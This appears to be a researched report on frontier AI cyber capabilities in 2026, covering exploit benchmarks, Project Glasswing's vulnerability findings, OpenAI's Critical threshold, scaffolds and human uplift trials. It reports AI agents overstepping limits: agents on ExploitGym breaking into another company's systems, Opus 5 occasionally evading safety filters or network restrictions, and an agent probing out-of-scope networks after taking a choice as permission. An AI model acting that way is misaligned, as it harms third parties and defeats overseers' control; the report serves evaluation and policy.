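This test covered only exploitation, since the models started from known flaws. There were five attempts at each of 50 crashes, so the 181 successes are not necessarily 181 different exploits. The engine also ran without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have needed a way through the sandbox.

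In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in up-to-date open-source software and graded the worst failure they could cause. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so in ten. That rate is low, but an attacker needs only one flaw in the right program.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the public evidence from outside the company. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

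Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners found far more vulnerabilities once they had the model, but they also spent far more on the search. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. The people who maintain curl had already used several AI scanners, so earlier tools may have found most of its vulnerabilities.

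### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. The project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

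The partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Outsiders could check few of these claims. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had yet to fix over 99% of the flaws it had found, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'", and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Software makers had good reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy also let Anthropic choose its examples.

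Anthropic's partial answer was to publish a digital fingerprint of each hidden report. When it releases the report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. A match proves Anthropic had written the report by the date it published the fingerprint. It does not prove that the flaw was serious or show how many searches found nothing.

### How many findings were real, serious and fixed

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, and it publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed the first figures in May, and a November update (Anthropic, 2026) gave later ones.

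| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real, out of those reviewed | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) | 6,009 of 6,376 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The May review figures cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical, while the November figures cover all severities. By November, reviewers had examined only 17% of the candidates, starting with those that looked most serious, so the 94.2% figure may not hold for the other 31,590. That figure also includes real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without having the outside firms check them.

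The model overestimated how many findings were serious. Of the 1,752 it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Maintainers were even more sceptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings may be the better guide to practical danger.

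The number of fixes is in dispute. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault repeated that figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It comes from the ledger of individual findings that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The 629 in the table comes from Anthropic's summary page, which includes patches even when the maintainer never replied to the report. Anthropic has not reconciled the two figures, but even the higher one is under 2% of the candidates.

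People are the bottleneck because they have to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a fix that breaks nothing else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale.

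In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to maintainers who ask for them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the maintainers to check the findings. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity.

VulnCheck also linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

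### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Searches for zero-days are hard to compare because each model may look in different places and nobody knows how many flaws exist. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks from academic researchers that instead give every model the same known flaws and ask it to build exploits.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 Chrome flaws, which AISI and its US counterpart later used to test Kimi K3. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it. A program then checks for 16 capabilities, which range from triggering the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview managed to run such code on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Cheng and colleagues compared did so in the standard setup.

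ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in Chrome's engine, the core of the Linux operating system and many open-source programs. Models have two hours for each flaw, and the standard version switches off some defences. A model must retrieve hidden text, and a second model judges whether it used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including solutions through other flaws, the totals are 226 and 36.

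Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%), but many of the flaws probably cannot give an attacker the required level of control. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% can. If the figure is 65%, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of memory

Less than four months after Cheng and colleagues published those results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The 41 flaws were public, and people had written about several of them.

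OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same software that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far less text. This comparison is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although a model could still be recalling the flaws if its training data ended after they became public. While attempting these tasks, Astra also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have read about, and used them in an exploit.

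Anthropic dealt with the same problem by using 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 attacks became known after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. The size of the gap depends partly on how much money was in the contracts that only Mythos Preview could exploit.

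### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Each has a goal that testers can verify but no prepared route to it. Some require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
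|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and the models' results did not match them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Human specialists may misjudge which challenges are difficult for a model, so the overall rise from 34 to 86 is more informative than the results for any one level.

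GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during testing. One, in a widely used database, let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device alter text messages that it had permission only to read. A third gave control of a browser component, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

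### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Its "Critical" level of cyber capability is above "High", and a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. One is to find zero-days of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, all without human intervention. The other is to attack hardened targets in a new way, given only a high-level goal. AISI's Zero Energy range is most relevant to this second condition.

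OpenAI said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The perfect ExploitBench score could not have met the first condition, because the benchmark supplies known flaws. In expert-led tests, which gave the most relevant results, Astra found zero-days in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and reached the underlying computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

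It is a matter of judgement whether this meets the condition as worded. The condition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. It also requires that no human intervene, while OpenAI wrote in its summary only that nobody guided "each step". Irregular, which tested the same model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI would have taken a greater risk by waiting for a clearer case. The rating also had a downside for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

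The threshold measures only hacking skill, but OpenAI intended the safeguards it triggers both to stop malicious users and to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI had a recent reason to worry about the model's own actions, because agents taking the ExploitGym test had broken into another company's systems.

### Who finds the flaw first

Finding a flaw can help attackers or defenders. If the software maker learns of it first and fixes it, an attacker with an equally good model gains nothing from finding it later. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

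Defenders found more flaws in 2026. Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that a group of notable organisations published about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. More spending on searching for flaws probably explains some of the increase. Defenders can fix each published flaw, but the patch protects only those who install it.

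Glasswing's head start lasted about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete exploits without human help. Earlier that month, Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched flaws from its open-source scan, out of more than 26,000 candidates. Partners had fixed many others in their own products, but most of the open-source candidates had not yet been checked.

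Wider access to such models also makes keeping flaws secret less useful. Researchers who report a flaw conventionally give the software maker 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, because different people are increasingly finding the same flaws.

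Suppose that each month there is a chance r that someone else finds a given flaw. The chance that this happens within n months is then:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If r, the monthly chance that someone else finds the flaw, is 10% (an invented figure), the chance that someone finds it is 10% over one month and 27% over three. If better models raise r to 30%, those chances rise to 30% and 66%. A three-month wait would then more likely than not give someone else, possibly an attacker, time to find the flaw.

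A shorter deadline helps only if the fix arrives in time, because publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every attacker, including those who could not have found it themselves. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for hard-to-update software, such as that in critical infrastructure, and will supply a suggested patch where it can. For other flaws, it will wait 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, so users will have less time to install updates.

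## Whether hacking skill comes from general ability

On 30 April 2026 AISI published its first evaluation of GPT-5.5, which roughly matched Mythos Preview within weeks of that model's announcement. AISI suggested that offensive cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch reported that, if so, further increases could follow quickly. Some coverage, including The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, presented the by-product idea as AISI's conclusion rather than a possibility.

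If general ability produces hacking skill, a high hacking score is also evidence of what an agent can do in other fields, which would link the threat models for cyberattacks and autonomy. But a model could be a poor hacker and still a very capable agent if hacking skill depends mainly on special training or on the scaffold.

Hacking draws on ordinary technical skills. Looking for a flaw is much like debugging, and a long attack needs planning and recovery from mistakes, as any long project does. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, earlier models struggled with basic logic and coding, and also failed at the foundations of hacking, such as checking a simple program for memory errors. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve hard capture-the-flag tasks with Claude Code,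 a general coding agent.

GPT-5.5 is a general model too. AISI tested the standard version, without the further cyber training that OpenAI gives to some variants. The blog monkfrom.earth calls the results the strongest evidence yet that hacking skill is a side effect of general ability. But OpenAI could have included hacking exercises in the standard model's training, and AISI's scores can't show whether it did.

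### Doubling times for cyber and software tasks

AISI compared its cyber time horizons with METR's horizons for software tasks. Both series use an 80% success rate and begin in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months and the software horizon every 4.2 months. Dropping a single model can change the cyber doubling time by more than the difference between the two, so the difference may not be real.

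The doubling times for cyber and software horizons match less closely over a longer period. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured cyber horizons at a 50% success rate. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes its doubling time for these horizons as 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a software doubling time of 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months, over its whole record, which also starts in 2019.

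| Source of estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, using METR's data | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2019 | 6.5 months |

At a doubling time of 9.8 months, hacking skill would grow about 70-fold in five years, while software skill, at 6.5 months, would grow about 600-fold. Software skill grew much faster for most of the record, and the two have grown at similar rates only recently. Hacking skill could still be a by-product of general ability, since hacking may require a minimum level of coding ability that models reached late.

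*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months, using new and harder tasks. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the cyber trend. Because the two estimates cover different models, the difference between them is not evidence that software skill is again growing faster than hacking skill.

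Doubling times are safer to compare than the horizons themselves. If METR's human timings are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

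### Why parallel trends do not prove a common cause

Any two quantities that grow exponentially are perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale, whatever causes the growth. Correlations between benchmarks can mislead in a similar way, because newer models score higher on almost everything. Hacking scores would therefore rise along with scores in many unrelated subjects.

Developers might be training each skill separately, with budgets that grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress is more uneven where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's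 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Hacking results, like coding results, are easy to check automatically, so the same training method works on both. The two skills could therefore improve together even if practice at one did nothing for the other. The tests also overlap, because METR's suite draws on HCAST, a collection that includes some cybersecurity tasks.

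A better test is whether a model that is unusually good at software for its release date is also unusually good at hacking. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend. When AISI added the model to METR's software data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This is weak evidence of a bigger jump in hacking than in software, because one extra model can't move a fitted line very far.

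### Claude models without cyber training

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with hacking tasks and once without. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, is a rougher test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 still became substantially better at them.

The improvement was uneven. OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test, measures how well a model can find vulnerabilities and then exploit them with little human guidance. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the more restricted Mythos 5, but it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 or ahead of it on many tests outside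 cybersecurity.

General ability seems to have been enough to find flaws but not to exploit them. One plausible reason is that programmers look for flaws every day, but few ordinary software jobs involve turning one into an attack. Anthropic describes Opus 5 tracing a bug in a popular open-source program to its root cause and fixing a case that the community's patch had missed. A model can practise this kind of work without hacking exercises.

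Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size and in other parts of their training, so the missing cyber tasks are not the only possible explanation for the gap in exploitation. Although Anthropic left out those tasks, it still trained Opus 5 on public web pages, many of which discuss computer security. Opus 5's results suggest that a model can learn to find flaws without practising on hacking exercises, but they don't show whether it could do so without having read about security.

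The system card says only that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". Anthropic used similar words about Claude Sonnet 5, which it rates as significantly less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Both statements are the company's interpretation, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause.

Opus 4.7 is the best evidence that a model can improve in general without improving at hacking. While training it, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, ITPro reports. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it on cyber. Holding hacking skill down over several releases was harder. Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 then outperformed Opus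 4.8 on cyber despite the same restraint in training. It remained behind Anthropic's strongest models at hacking, and Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms it on almost all the cyber tests run on both.

OpenAI, by contrast, has adapted some models for cyber work. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber further training for use by defenders whose identity it has verified. These models also refuse fewer requests, which raises a model's score even if it has learned nothing, so a higher score would not by itself show that the training added skill. According to monkfrom.earth, the extra training "adds permissions, not power". AISI tested neither variant, so its results don't show whether this is right. A fair test would compare each variant with the standard model after testers had switched off the standard model's refusals.

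### How much the scaffold contributes

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a hacking score comes from the model and how much from the software around it. They used a very small model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The whole system ran on a consumer laptop in about four minutes.

The target was a program of about 550 lines, written for the experiment, with nine planted vulnerabilities, each of a different type. It also contained harmless code that looked suspicious. In the assisted version, seven agents based on the small model worked alongside conventional security tools, including rules that flag risky patterns in code, a hand-made set of test inputs and a program that detects memory errors. In the autonomous version, the researchers removed the pattern rules, the hand-made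 inputs and a step that tidied up the labels on findings, and counted only what the model found itself.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Assisted | 9 of 9 |
| Autonomous, counting crashes caused by the model's own inputs | 0 of 9 |
| Autonomous, counting vulnerable lines that the model identified | 2 of 9 |

The small model had contributed almost nothing to the perfect score. Pattern rules and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine findings, and another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code.

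Riegler and colleagues had refined the scaffold over five versions against these same nine flaws, so they do not treat 9 of 9 as an estimate of how it would perform on others. They also tested only one size of model, and a stronger one might have needed much less help. The result is best read as a warning about measurement, not as evidence that a scaffold can turn a weak model into a good hacker, because conventional tools did nearly all the work and an attacker could have used them without AI.

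Scaffolds play a more active role in research with larger models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system from another group that automatically searches for better scaffolds. With the same model, success on 89 general computing tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 graphics chips for a week. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding from its user.

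These findings weaken the idea that hacking skill depends entirely on the model. They may still be compatible with the claim that hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, because the 89 tasks were not specifically about hacking. A scaffold that helps an agent with computing work in general may also help it attack computers.

Riegler and colleagues also found that automated grading can exaggerate danger. They had five copies of the small model make 225 attempts to get harmful content out of each of two older models. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the AI judge counted 60.9% as successes and the human reader counted 45.8%. There was only one human reader, though three automated graders using a stricter rubric also rated GPT-4o as much worse than Claude Sonnet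 4.

### Cryptography

Mathematical and coding ability can also affect security when no agent breaks into anything. Several cases since September 2026 come from cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep data secret and prove who sent it.

RSA, one of the oldest encryption systems still in use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes how that record was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The advance came from coding rather than new mathematics, as the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that were otherwise idle.

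Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. A standard formula for the work needed to factor a number N by the best public method makes this plausible:

Work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, an 896-bit key takes about 7 times as much work to break as an 829-bit key, and a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit key. US standards require at least 2,048 bits, which would take about a billion times as much work as 1,024 bits, so the danger is to old equipment that still uses short keys. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks, according to a November 2026 report on Digg.

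On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of mathematical results from an internal Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a regular structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential.

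The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack and found that it does not break the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it expects the attack to improve, but it still advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

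The cryptography results support the by-product claim only in the limited sense that general skills can weaken defences everyone relies on. They are not evidence that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at breaking into systems. Hacking tests would probably also miss this kind of danger, because a short cryptography exercise with a planted weakness doesn't measure whether a model can discover a new attack on a public standard.

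### What this means for a rule based on cyber scores

If hacking skill is mostly a by-product of general ability, a government that places extra requirements only on models above a cyber-score threshold will also cover broadly capable agents, including those from developers who never set out to build a hacking model. The number of such models would grow quickly. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would take about 14 months to reach a threshold set at eight times today's best time horizon. Open-weight models would follow. Clark quotes Lyptus Research's finding that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which is one doubling at Lyptus's recent rate.

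If targeted training matters a lot, the rule will miss some capable agents. A threshold based on writing exploits could cover Mythos 5 and exempt Opus 5, although Anthropic judges the two comparable at AI research and development. While monitoring outputs, Anthropic also found Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's, though Opus 5's weaker exploit skill would limit the damage from such an attempt.

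A developer could also avoid the rule by training a model to be worse at exploiting flaws, much as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7. That would make the model less useful to criminals, but its other abilities would go unexamined. The rule's effect would also depend on the test used, since a threshold based on finding flaws would treat Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost identically.

When the scaffold supplies much of the skill, a developer's score is only a lower bound on what others can achieve with the same model. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds the scaffold should also have a duty to assess the complete system. Under European guidance, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it falls below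 that threshold. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore a duty to assess, so they would also keep restrictions on models.

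## Experiments with human hackers

A rule based on a model's own test scores doesn't account for the person using it. That person can get worse results than the model would alone by ignoring its good advice, or better results by noticing when it is stuck. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices who could use several AI models outperformed novices who had only the internet, but the models often did better still on their own. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for hacking in *Beyond Automation*, where 13 of 20 people using an agent got beyond the outer part of a test network and the same agent working alone never did.

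The score a model gets working alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what someone would achieve with it, and the score doesn't measure what that person could have done with other tools.

### What a sound trial needs

A sound trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and their motivation alone could make them do better. The control group keeps search engines and ordinary hacking tools, since a real attacker would have them. The tasks should resemble a real attack, with several stages and hours of work.

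*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is a good model for experiments with human hackers, although it studied laboratory work. The 2026 trial randomly assigned novices to use either AI or only the internet during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered the design before the trial began and the analysis plan before they knew which group each result came from, so they could not choose the comparison with the most striking result afterwards.

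Trials also need enough people. If p1 is the success rate without AI and p2 the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI, an invented figure. A trial then needs about 71 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 28% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 15% takes about 683 per group. The hacking trials so far have been much smaller than that, so they can easily miss a modest uplift. A result that is "not statistically significant" could plausibly be due to chance, but AI may still have made a difference.

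### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security and half had technical jobs outside security. Each participant spent an hour on a simulated attack without AI, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 in a chat window.

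With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and spent less than two minutes less on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. Because results varied so much from person to person, the trial could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

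The trial also had no separate control group, because everyone used the AI second. Practice in the first hour may have made the model look more useful than it was, but some sessions may have overlapped with participants' meetings, which would have made it look less useful. Having half the participants use the AI first would have helped separate its effect from that of practice.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 was a poor hacker by itself. In 85 autonomous runs against a Windows machine, all its attempts to exploit a vulnerability failed.

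### The RAND trial for AISI

AISI commissioned RAND to run a much larger trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

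Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence about how much AI helped.

An 18-point gain would be important if it were real. With the hypothetical 10% starting rate above, confirming it would take about 71 novices in each group, but RAND had only about 78 people of all skill levels in each group. The trial is evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent attackers, but it is weaker evidence that they gave no help.

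Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished, so it understates the time AI saved if AI helped some slower novices finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the early help may have given people basic skills or the motivation to continue. If so, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, which matters more to a government than a small change in each person's success rate.

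Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore shows fairly well what an ordinary customer could do with these models, but not what someone could do with a downloaded model that has no safeguards.

### Trials at universities

Few other researchers have published controlled trials of hacking with AI, and developers seldom publish trials like Meta's. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single researcher with no hacking experience and took its benchmarks from a survey of 29 competitors. Amazon combined automated tests with studies by experts in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), but such studies can measure uplift only if they include a comparison group.

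*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which many attacks require. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with AI features for one of them, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts. Experts gained little, and the AI's false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes set them back.

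That rate is a score for understanding divided by the time taken, so someone can double it by working twice as fast without understanding any more. Basque and colleagues also recruited mainly through their own contacts and sought people who already used AI for this work, so their novices may have been better at using it than a typical beginner.

Yu and colleagues ran the most recent trial and found by far the clearest benefit from AI. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of the network. The AI was Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work. Experts checked each finding and scored its severity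 from 1 to 8.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the people with AI, 65% reached an internal machine, compared with 15% of those without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. With only 20 people in each group, the true uplift could plausibly be from about 20 to 70 points.

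The size of the effect may depend heavily on this particular network. Of the 13 AI users who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same web application, so a single fix might have removed most of the gain. Two people without AI got in by a route that no AI user managed to exploit. The highest score, 158, also went to someone without AI.

Recordings of the sessions suggest that people helped by keeping the agent from getting stuck or stopping too soon. The agent working alone kept investigating an application that led nowhere. One participant saw the agent stall on that application and sent it to a different one, which led into the internal network. Another rejected the agent's conclusion that it had run out of options, and the agent then found a way in. A third accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

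People with AI also broke the rules of the test much more often. They made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without AI, although four participants accounted for 87% of the 505. In one case the agent suggested testing a forbidden network among other options, and when the participant chose it, the agent treated the choice as permission. Nobody in the trial was trying to cause harm, so a test that measured only how much AI helps malicious users would have missed this result.

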